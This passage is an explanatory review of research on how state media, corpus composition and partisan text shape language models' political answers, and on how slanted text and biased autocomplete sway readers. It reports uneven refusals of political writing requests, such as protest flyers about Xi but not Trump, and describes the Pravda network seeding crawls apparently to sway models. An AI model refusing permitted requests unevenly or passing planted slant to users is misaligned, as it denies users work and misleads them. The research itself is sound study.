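It is less clear why random web text also made the answers more favourable. The team had removed documents that resembled official ones, but it could not restore what censors had deleted, so the remaining text may have contained little criticism. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese writers may also view China more favourably than English-language writers do, even without state influence. A third explanation is that Llama 2 had learned about China mostly from English text, so almost any Chinese text would have moved its answers towards the views common in Chinese. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

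The slant survived fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning was brief and the team did not use preference training. Translating the instructions into Chinese weakened the effect, so later training in the language of the slanted text may counteract the slant better than training in English. The official text also came at the end of pretraining, when new text has the most influence. A commercial developer would normally mix it with everything else, and Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave the same overall pattern.

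The model's answers in other languages also became more favourable to China. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, followed by Japanese and then Korean. The same order holds for how many tokens each shares with the simplified Chinese of the added text. Answers in English changed less, and so did answers about other countries.

### The same question in Chinese and English

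The researchers used this difference between languages to test commercial models whose training they could not control. If official Chinese text had influenced a model, a question about China should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English. They put questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers so that both were in the same language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China. For other questions they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so the model was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

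When language models judged answers to a larger set of questions, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. In each family, the percentage was higher for the more capable model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

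The gap remained when the researchers replaced their own questions with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 30% asked for information or an opinion, and 47% asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, so a slant could also reach readers who never used the chatbot.

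We can't tell what causes a gap between languages from the gap alone. Post-training may have made a model more cautious in Chinese, or taught it to guess what a Chinese speaker would like to hear. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations on its own, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

The gap also appears in newer models. *Model Audit*, another page on the project website, reports more favourable answers in Chinese from all nine models in a 2026 test, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. For this test, the researchers dropped any question that the model refused in either language, whereas in the original test a refusal went to the judge and usually lost to a real answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions, so its result covers fewer of them.

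The new test also shows that the measure can miss a slant that appears in both languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had a gap of only 59% to 41% on questions about China. It described China's political system in official terms in English as well, so its Chinese answers had little room to be more favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language, and puts this model's odds of giving the answer more favourable to China at about 40 times the average. Someone could also exploit this weakness to hide a slant. Waight and colleagues note that secretly translating questions would let a company remove the language gap without removing the influence of state media from the training data.

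Political refusals probably come from developers' rules and post-training rather than from state media in the corpus. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes how Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country that restricts such speech, and 14% when it was in a freer one. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers about Xi, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. The models probably share much of their web text, so state media in the corpus is an unlikely explanation for such large differences. Refusals are also visible to users, who may not notice a favourable description.

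### Thirty-seven other countries

If state media influence models in this way, the effect should appear wherever a government controls most of the news in a language. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models around 134 questions on each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in both the national language and English. They then compared the answers with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

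The less press freedom a country had, the more often models answered more favourably in its own language. In the freest countries, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the local language. The overall pattern generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, so the languages of less free countries don't make models more positive about governments in general.

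This is only a correlation. The countries with the least press freedom include Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, whose languages probably have little text online. The freest group is four Nordic and two Baltic countries. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages with little training text, so the effect of press control is hard to separate from the effect of having little text.

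*Cross-National Audit* reports the same relation for newer models. Again, the researchers left out refused questions, which made up 33.6% of the total for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If models mostly refuse the harshest questions, the remaining answers don't allow a fair comparison between models.

### Flooding and censorship

A government can make text one-sided by publishing large amounts of favourable material (flooding), or by preventing other accounts of events from being published or deleting them (censorship). If a censor removes documents before the crawler arrives, even the unfiltered crawl does not contain them.

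Waight and colleagues discuss both flooding and censorship, but their design can isolate only flooding. Their searches of CulturaX and their tests of memorised phrases can find only text that exists. The continued pretraining added official articles and removed nothing. The comparisons between languages can't separate the effects of flooding and censorship from each other or from those of other differences between the two bodies of text. In the dam example, adding articles about jobs can shift the proportions as much as deleting articles about displaced villages, and a tester who saw only the model's answers could not easily tell which had happened.

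Even the unscripted news does not isolate the effect of censorship, because it may favour the government through what editors wrote or through what they left out, and the model learns from both. Measuring censorship separately would require an experiment that nobody in the project ran: training two models on the same Chinese text and giving only one of them the missing accounts, perhaps from archives outside China.

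*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models did worse on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese than in English. The paper suggests that censorship removes Taiwan-friendly views from Chinese websites and news aggregators. It also notes that China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan, and that Taiwan's strict copyright law may keep Taiwanese text out of training data. Either could produce a similar imbalance in the data without censorship.

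Independent newspapers can also contribute to the imbalance. Many have paywalls, and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data, while state outlets are often free to read.

A government can influence language models through state media without intending to. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary they wrote for the political science website Good Authority, they say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect governments to try in the future.

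### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) says the network is almost certainly intended to influence language models. DFRLab counted 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024, and about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a list of its pages, which crawlers can use to copy the whole site quickly.

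A single monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if one crawl held all 40,000, they would make up only 0.002% of it. As with the Chinese documents, their share of the text on a particular subject matters more. Pravda articles might dominate the text on a minor event that few others covered, but DFRLab did not measure this. It still predicts that the pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers.

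The count alone does not support that prediction. A page in Common Crawl may never reach a training corpus. For example, Olmo 3's web text ends in 2024, so it can include few of these pages. Training on a page may also leave a model's answers unchanged. DFRLab cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that is the number needed to plant a backdoor, whereas other reporting on the same events can dilute the effect of Pravda articles.

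DFRLab could not directly test the network's effect on a model. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few very large base models available to the public, but that model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. DFRLab instead gave the model the openings of older articles to see whether it could continue them.

The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model did not reproduce text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

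Common Crawl's crawler missed articles on Chinese sites in a network called Glassbridge because the articles appear only after a browser runs a program on the page, which the crawler does not do. The pages that DFRLab checked in the archive contained no article text. Press releases on Glassbridge sites loaded without such a program, and the model could reproduce one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq war.

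Reciting an article also doesn't show that the model has adopted its view. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it might complete the RT article and still describe the laboratory story as false when asked about it. Waight and colleagues compared answers from models trained with and without scripted news, but DFRLab did not make a similar comparison for the propaganda.

A developer who knows the Pravda network's domains can block them, and DFRLab recommends checking public archives for such material before training. Blocking domains would work much less well against Chinese official text, because most of it is on sites with no known connection to the government or the press. The Pravda network, the campaign most clearly intended to influence models, may therefore be easier to remove.

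### Refuting a claim and resisting a frame

Commercial chatbots can often reject foreign propaganda when someone asks about a specific false story. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. The researchers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread. For each, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They asked six chatbots that could search the web all 30 questions in English.

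On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots pointed out the error. Under a looser standard, an answer failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all. By that standard, the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often.

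These results provide little evidence about pretraining. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers collected the answers in mid-July 2026. Many of the stories were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, so the chatbots mostly had to rely on what they found online. Training may still have helped them judge the sources.

Search can also lead a chatbot to repeat propaganda that wasn't in its training data. In an earlier NewsGuard test, described by the national-security site Lawfare, several chatbots presented false corruption stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. Developers can correct these errors relatively quickly. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its search engine had answered badly, the engine stopped producing AI summaries for them. Developers can also block a site from search results, but that doesn't remove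 an association the model learned in pretraining.

Refuting a false story is also a different ability from resisting a frame. The chatbot can check the claim in the monastery question, because a reliable report can establish who shelled the building. NPR also reports research in which including fact-checks in the training data greatly improved models' answers, presumably because fact-checks state directly that a claim is false. But an account of the dam that leaves out the villages contains nothing for a fact-check to refute, and NPR's scoring cannot count such an omission as an error. Similarly, a question about how China is governed does not prompt a chatbot to warn that "people's democracy" is the party's own term.

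In another NewsGuard test, reported in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots about ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. The relative difference was much larger for common phrases from Chinese propaganda, which appeared in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones.

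ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi repeated false claims more often in English than in Mandarin. But in one case, Pi used the Chinese government's wording without repeating the false claim. When the researchers asked it in English to write a post repeating a false story about Taiwan's foreign minister, it refused. In Mandarin, it didn't write the post either, but it answered that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" and called this common sense. A test that checked only whether Pi repeated the story would have missed this.

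The differences between languages in this test could come from search results, training data or both. When asked in English, Mistral's chatbot rejected a false story about a petition against Taiwan's president, but in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. The Mandarin search may have returned worse sources. Testing the influence of training would require repeating the questions with web search switched off. If the gap remained, search could not be the cause, but post-training in Mandarin still could be.

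## The political content of open training corpora

Waight and colleagues found official text in a Chinese corpus by matching it word for word against the scripts. Most political slant has no script to match, so measuring it requires someone to judge which way individual documents lean, which is possible when the corpus is public. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for the training data of three open models and compared the results with the models' answers. They later revised the paper to cover Olmo 3 instead of Olmo 2, which changed many of the figures.

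### Sampling and classifying

The three models' pretraining corpora do not overlap. Olmo 3 trained on Dolma 3 and, during midtraining, on a smaller collection called Dolmino 3. Falcon 2 trained on RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl, and Pythia on an older collection called The Pile. Only Olmo 3 also has public data for every stage of post-training.

Classifying a whole corpus would cost too much, so Ceron and colleagues drew documents at random, including 200,000 each from RefinedWeb and The Pile. If a share p of a corpus leans left, the estimate from n documents has a standard error of

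√[p(1 − p)/n],

or about 0.04 percentage points when p is 4% and n is 200,000. Chance therefore hardly affects the overall shares. But a random sample is almost useless for a narrow subject. If 10,000 of the roughly 3 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix were about the dam, a sample of 200,000 would on average contain fewer than one of them.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan wording, support for either side's policies, and which aspects of an issue the document emphasised or left out. If only one model assigned a lean, the document received that label. If they assigned opposite leans, it received Gemma's label. "Neutral" covers both documents without political content and political ones without an evident lean.

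A second classifier labeled documents as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as restricting migration or expanding environmental protection. To score the models on the same policies, the team gave them many wordings of 239 statements from voting-advice websites, which match voters with parties.

### More left than right

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

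| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3, post-training | 6.28 |
| DPO data | Olmo 3, post-training | 4.47 |

About 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining corpora had a political leaning, compared with 2.5% in the post-training data. However, the political material in the post-training data was more one-sided.

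In Dolma 3, the left- and right-leaning documents share 16 of their 20 most common topics, including elections, climate change and Israel. The other four on the left concern LGBTQ and minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy, gender equality, and racism in the media. On the right they are net neutrality, markets, taxation and Christianity.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also come from different kinds of site. In the earlier version of the paper, which covered Olmo 2, established news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents in the midtraining data but only 1% of the right-leaning ones. Blogs supplied 7% of the left-leaning documents and 21% of the right-leaning ones. The largest sources on the left were *The Guardian* and *HuffPost*, while those on the right included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian sites.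 A model trained on this data would learn the left's arguments more often from professional journalists and the right's more often from bloggers. The ratios do not measure this difference.

### Errors in the ratios

The team tested its classifier on articles from 94 American news outlets that human annotators had labelled. Each of the two models on its own found only about half of the left-leaning articles but around 70% of the right-leaning ones. If the same is true of the corpora, the ratios understate the excess of left-leaning text.

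Errors on neutral text could distort the ratios in either direction. Used alone, each model wrongly labeled 9% to 10% of neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. The rate for ordinary web pages must be lower, because only 5.4% of all documents received a political label. But nearly all documents are neutral, so even a 1% error rate would produce more than a sixth of those labels. The instructions may also bias the result, because they list "death tax" as right-leaning and "estate tax" as left-leaning, although "estate tax" is also the ordinary legal name.

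Ceron and colleagues also checked the ratio without relying on the classifier's labels, by counting documents from known news outlets. In Dolma 3, 1.09% of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.20% from right-leaning ones, a ratio of more than five to one. But their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so the average left-leaning outlet supplied only about one and a half times as many documents as the average right-leaning one. The count supports the direction of the imbalance but is weak evidence of its size.

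The earlier version of the paper used a different classifier, Llama 3.1 70B, and found ratios of 2.75 in Olmo 2's pretraining corpus and 11.8 in its SFT data. The lower ratios for Olmo 3 could reflect different data or the change of classifier. The ratios for RefinedWeb and The Pile hardly changed between versions, so either the two classifiers agree closely on these corpora or the later version reused the old labels. If it reused them, the comparison with Dolma 3 is not exact.

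### What a count of positions leaves out

Documents that take the same position can still frame a subject differently. For the earlier version, the team had GPT-5 summarise left- and right-leaning documents on the same topics. On climate, the right-leaning documents stressed economic stability, national sovereignty and doubts about rapid regulation, while the left-leaning ones stressed urgency, scientific authority and fairness. If one article supported wind farms because they create jobs and another because they protect poor countries, both would count as support for environmental protection. Replacing all articles of one kind with the other would not change the score.

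Many slants also have no clear place on a left-right scale. An impersonal report on employment at the dam and a court ruling on the evictions would probably both count as neutral. A developer could delete every such ruling without changing the political balance measured by the audit.

### The correlation with the models' answers

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues used the Pearson correlation,

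r = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²],

where *x*ᵢ is the data's stance on policy i and *y*ᵢ is the model's. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, r averaged 0.88. With only eight policies, the individual values are uncertain. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, r was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66, and the interval included zero.

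The choice of policies creates a larger problem. The table gives the published document counts for RefinedWeb.

| Policy | Supporting it counts as | Documents in support | Documents opposed | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 839 | 217 | 79% |
| Liberal society | Left | 2,044 | 641 | 76% |
| Expanded social welfare state | Left | 658 | 310 | 68% |
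| Open foreign policy | Left | 475 | 307 | 61% |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 234 | 280 | 46% |
| Law and order | Right | 705 | 919 | 43% |
| Restrictive financial policy | Right | 287 | 689 | 29% |
| Liberal economic policy | Right | 397 | 1,153 | 26% |

An imaginary model that supports the first four policies and opposes the last four, all with equal strength, would give answers that correlate with the last column at 0.91, slightly better than Falcon 2's. Any model that leans left on everything, for whatever reason, will therefore appear to match its training data closely. A better test would score every policy from left to right, so that r measured only whether the data and the model lean most strongly on the same issues.

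Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used a longer list of questions, drawn from 32 US Supreme Court decisions, and found lower correlations. They searched for relevant documents by keyword, which works for narrow subjects where random sampling does not, and retrieved 206 on lethal injection from Dolma. Llama 3 70B scored how strongly each document supported the Court. The answers of two early Olmo assistants correlated with Dolma, their own training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63.

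But GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other public corpora, so a correlation like this can't show which corpus a model learned from. Estimating the make-up of an undisclosed corpus takes other methods. The scoring model's own leanings could also have biased the scores for every corpus. Neither audit changed any training data, so neither can show what caused a model's views. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own audit.

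### Filtering and blocking

The four pretraining and midtraining datasets contain similar political leanings on the eight policies, with an average correlation of 0.96. The choice of policies inflates this figure too, but the published counts still correlate strongly under a stricter check that always counts support for the left-wing side as positive. The correlation is then 0.98 between RefinedWeb and The Pile, and 0.95 between RefinedWeb and Olmo 2's pretraining corpus. Using the same classifier on every corpus may have made them look more alike than they are.

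These corpora lean the same way even though their developers filtered them differently, so ordinary quality filtering seems to have little effect on a corpus's overall political direction. It may affect how strong the lean is, since RefinedWeb and The Pile differed significantly from Olmo 3's data on foreign and economic policy. None of these developers was trying to produce a political slant, so the similarity is not evidence about what deliberate selection could do.

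Selection also happens before any filter runs, when websites decide whether to let crawlers in. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 58% of politically neutral ones blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 20% of left-leaning and 4% of right-leaning ones. Among outlets with a record of accurate reporting, 55% blocked it.

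They also report that the share of text from "hyperpartisan" sites in FineWeb, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, but they do not claim that blocking caused the rise. A site counts as hyperpartisan if mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans share its links on Twitter, so the label describes the site's audience rather than its content. Word pairs typical of the left-wing sites include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency, which suggests that the group contains a lot of ordinary academic text.

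Still, the same analysis shows how changing a corpus's sources changes which words appear together in it. Compared with sites that both parties share, left-wing sites more often use "immigrant" in the same sentence as "detention", and right-wing sites more often use it with "illegal".

### Base models and assistants

Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way politically as the finished assistant, though less clearly, and concluded that the match between data and model is largely in place after pretraining. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) instead attributes the lean mainly to post-training, based on three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers to survey questions, while the tuned versions answered as consistently as strong partisans.

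The two results may be compatible. Base models often fail to answer the question, which makes any lean look weaker than it is. Pretraining could supply the associations, and post-training could then make the model express them consistently. Olmo 3's post-training data leans in the same direction as its pretraining data, and more strongly, so comparing the two stages cannot separate their effects.

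Post-training can also suppress a political lean in a model's text. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers shifted a model's internal vectors in directions associated with partisan positions. The base model's text became partisan, but the instruction-tuned version's stayed balanced. The paper also reports that an internal partisan score moved by the same amount in both versions, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the score depends only on the direction of the shift and would move equally in any model.

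### Training on partisan text

To find out whether political text makes a model lean, researchers have to change the model's training data. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected six corpora of similar size, three from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and three from left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit forums, using the non-political forums as the centre. They then continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus.

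The team measured the models with the Political Compass test, which uses 62 statements to score social and economic views, each from −10 to 10. Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text to the right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

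Feng and colleagues also trained the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech. On one dataset, the four partisan versions had almost identical overall accuracy, between 88.3% and 88.8%. But the version trained on left-wing news was more accurate than the one trained on right-wing Reddit at recognising hatred of Black people (89.9% versus 88.0%), and slightly less accurate for hatred of white people. Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed these small differences.

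The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's political leaning, but it does not identify which feature of the text is responsible, because left- and right-wing forums differ in subject and style as well as in political position. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the team did not train them as assistants. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) is a later study of finished assistants. It reports that models that learn an ideology from example answers on some topics apply it to others.

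Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, held the subject matter much more constant. They matched 52,304 political articles in Wikipedia with articles on the same subjects in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok wrote. In Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four language models, including Grok, judged 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians from the two encyclopedias. The models rated Grokipedia as less neutral overall and particularly favourable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia as favourable to socially liberal ones.

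Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of two Qwen3 assistants on one encyclopedia or the other, using about 165 million tokens for the smaller assistant and 172 million for the larger. The assistants then debated simulated users who defended the same positions from either left- or right-wing values. For example, both kinds of user might oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the assistants ended up accepting the left-wing user's argument.

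| Assistant | No extra training | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, so part of the change comes from extra training of any kind. The difference between training on the two encyclopedias, 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger, better measures the effect of the choice of text. This comparison is close to a test of framing, because both sets of articles cover the same people and events. The effect also carried over from encyclopedia articles to a different task, deciding whose argument to accept in a debate.

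However, the articles differ in more than slant. A language model wrote all of Grokipedia, and its prose style or factual errors may have contributed to the result. The team also used assistants that had already gone through post-training, and tested them immediately after training them on the articles. The result therefore shows that training on one account of the same subjects rather than another can change a model's behaviour. It does not show that the change would survive if the articles were part of pretraining and post-training came later.

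## Whether readers are moved by slanted text, and whether they notice

Elbouanani and colleagues tested their retrained assistants on simulated users, so the experiment could not show whether a slanted model changes a real person's mind. Much of the evidence on whether slant changes people's minds is older than language models and comes from newspapers, television and questionnaires.

### News selection and what people think important

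During the 1968 US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They compared the answers with the amount of coverage each issue received in the news media that served the town. The correlation was about 0.97. That is weaker evidence than it seems because there were only five main issues, but most later comparisons of this kind have given correlations of at least 0.5. A correlation doesn't show that coverage changes what readers care about, since editors may cover crime because their readers already worry about it.

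Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, tested the direction of influence by editing the news. On four consecutive days, they showed residents of New Haven, Connecticut, what they said was the previous evening's network newscast. They had cut some stories and inserted others that ABC or NBC had aired earlier. Participants rated the importance of various national problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last.

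In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories, totalling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw none. The first group ranked defence sixth of eight problems at the start and second at the end. The other group's ranking of defence hardly changed.

The second experiment is closer to corpus curation, because each of its three groups saw extra stories about one problem and none about two others. The table shows how far each group's final rating of a problem, on a scale from 4 to 20, was above or below the value predicted from its first rating.

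| Problem rated | Saw pollution stories | Saw inflation stories | Saw defence stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 1.53 | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| Inflation | −0.11 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Defence | −0.44 | −0.34 | 0.76 |

The stories made pollution and defence seem more important to participants, but not inflation, which they had already rated 18.5 out of 20 on average. The negative figures are relative to a prediction based on all the participants, so a rise in one group pushes the others below zero. They do not show that omission made a problem seem less important. The ranks of pollution and defence did not change among participants who saw nothing about them, so four evenings without coverage had no visible effect on problems that everyone had already heard of. However, Iyengar and Kinder's *News That Matters*, a later book on a series of such experiments, concluded that issues the news ignores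 lose credibility with viewers.

The choice of stories also affected how participants judged President Carter, an effect that Iyengar and colleagues call priming. In the second experiment, ratings of his record on defence correlated with ratings of his overall performance at 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and at 0.53 among the others.

No participant expressed doubt about the stated purpose of the research, which was to learn how the public evaluates news programmes. Some objected to individual stories, and one viewer called a report on Soviet chemical weapons "very one sided". Viewers seem to have noticed slant within a single report more easily than slant in the selection of reports over four evenings.

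Participants who argued with the stories in this way changed their ratings less, and those who knew more about politics argued more. The number of stories people could remember made no difference. The groups were small, but the result suggests that readers would resist a slanted account of an obscure dam less than one of a familiar issue, because few would know enough to argue with it.

### The same facts in two wordings

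A change of wording can alter people's choices even when the facts stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% of another 155 students chose it when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die".

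The explanation is that each additional life saved or lost tends to matter less to people than the one before. If *v* is the value that someone attaches to an outcome, then saving 200 people is worth more than a third of the value of saving 600:

*v*(200) > ⅓ *v*(600).

This makes the certain option attractive. The same tendency makes 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better when the outcomes are described as deaths. The wording determines whether people think of the outcomes as gains or losses.

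This framing is narrower than the one in the dam example. The two descriptions of the disease programmes contain the same information, but a report about jobs and a report about evictions contain different facts, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to the dam reports. A more relevant finding is that people rarely work out the alternative description for themselves. Tversky and Kahneman write that people with a definite preference are "normally unaware of alternative frames".

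Another of their problems shows how much it can help to see the alternatives side by side. They asked 150 students to make two choices between gambles, one about gains and one about losses. The pair of choices that 73% made had the same odds as another available pair but left the student $10 worse off in each outcome. When the researchers added up the amounts and presented the two pairs directly, all 86 students in a new group chose the better one.

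### When readers meet both sides

Sniderman and Theriault argued in 2004 that framing experiments had neglected how often people hear both sides' frames in politics. In surveys, they gave some people one side's frame and others both. For example, they presented a rally by an extremist group as a matter of free speech, a risk to public safety, or both. A single frame moved opinions toward the side it favored. People who received both frames tended to choose the position that fit the values they already held.

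Chong and Druckman developed this approach in 2007. According to *Chong and Druckman framing public opinion in competitive democracies*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, they argued that earlier studies exaggerated the real-world importance of framing because most compared a single frame with none. They wrote one strong and one weak frame for each side of an issue and tested them in various combinations. Exposure to competing frames changed the effects of framing but didn't eliminate them, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it. A strong frame could prevail over a weak one even when people saw both.

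This is a reason to expect exclusion to influence readers more than changes of emphasis do. Suppose that a model has read the thinned corpus from the first section, in which 71% of the dam documents are about jobs. Suppose also that each of its answers adopts one frame, chosen independently in that proportion. The probability that a user who asks three questions will see the villages frame at least once is

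1 − 0.71³ ≈ 0.64.

It would be 0.88 with equal numbers of documents and zero with no village documents. Under these assumptions, most users of the thinned model would still encounter the competing frame. The difference between thinning and exclusion would be smaller if the model always chose its most likely opening.

Upsampling could still be useful despite Chong and Druckman's result about repetition, because it repeats documents in the model's training data, not in what the user reads. Repetition in the corpus affects which frame the user sees, even if seeing that frame again would have little further effect.

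### Autocomplete that takes a side

Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied how text from language models influences people in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays on public issues. Some wrote without help, while others had an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view," and the assistant offered to finish the sentence with a constitutional argument for making the punishment illegal.

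*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and others could press tab to accept phrases of about 24 words that GPT-3.5 suggested in favour of the tests. Participants then gave their own opinion on a scale from 1 to 5, among unrelated questions that helped hide the study's purpose. Those who had used the assistant were nearly half a point (almost an eighth of the scale's range) closer to its position than those who had written alone.

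The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the randomly assigned groups. But people who refused the suggestions were probably more likely to disagree with them, which would make the shift look smaller.

A third group read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and this had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. According to the abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, easier access to the biased information therefore cannot fully explain the influence. Reading a chatbot's answer is more like reading the list than like writing with the assistant, so half a point probably overestimates the effect of a slanted answer that someone only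 reads.

It is uncertain why writing with the assistant has a larger effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Dolan reports that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between such explanations.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the writing suggestions. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change. The shift therefore occurred across more than one subject, model and political direction.

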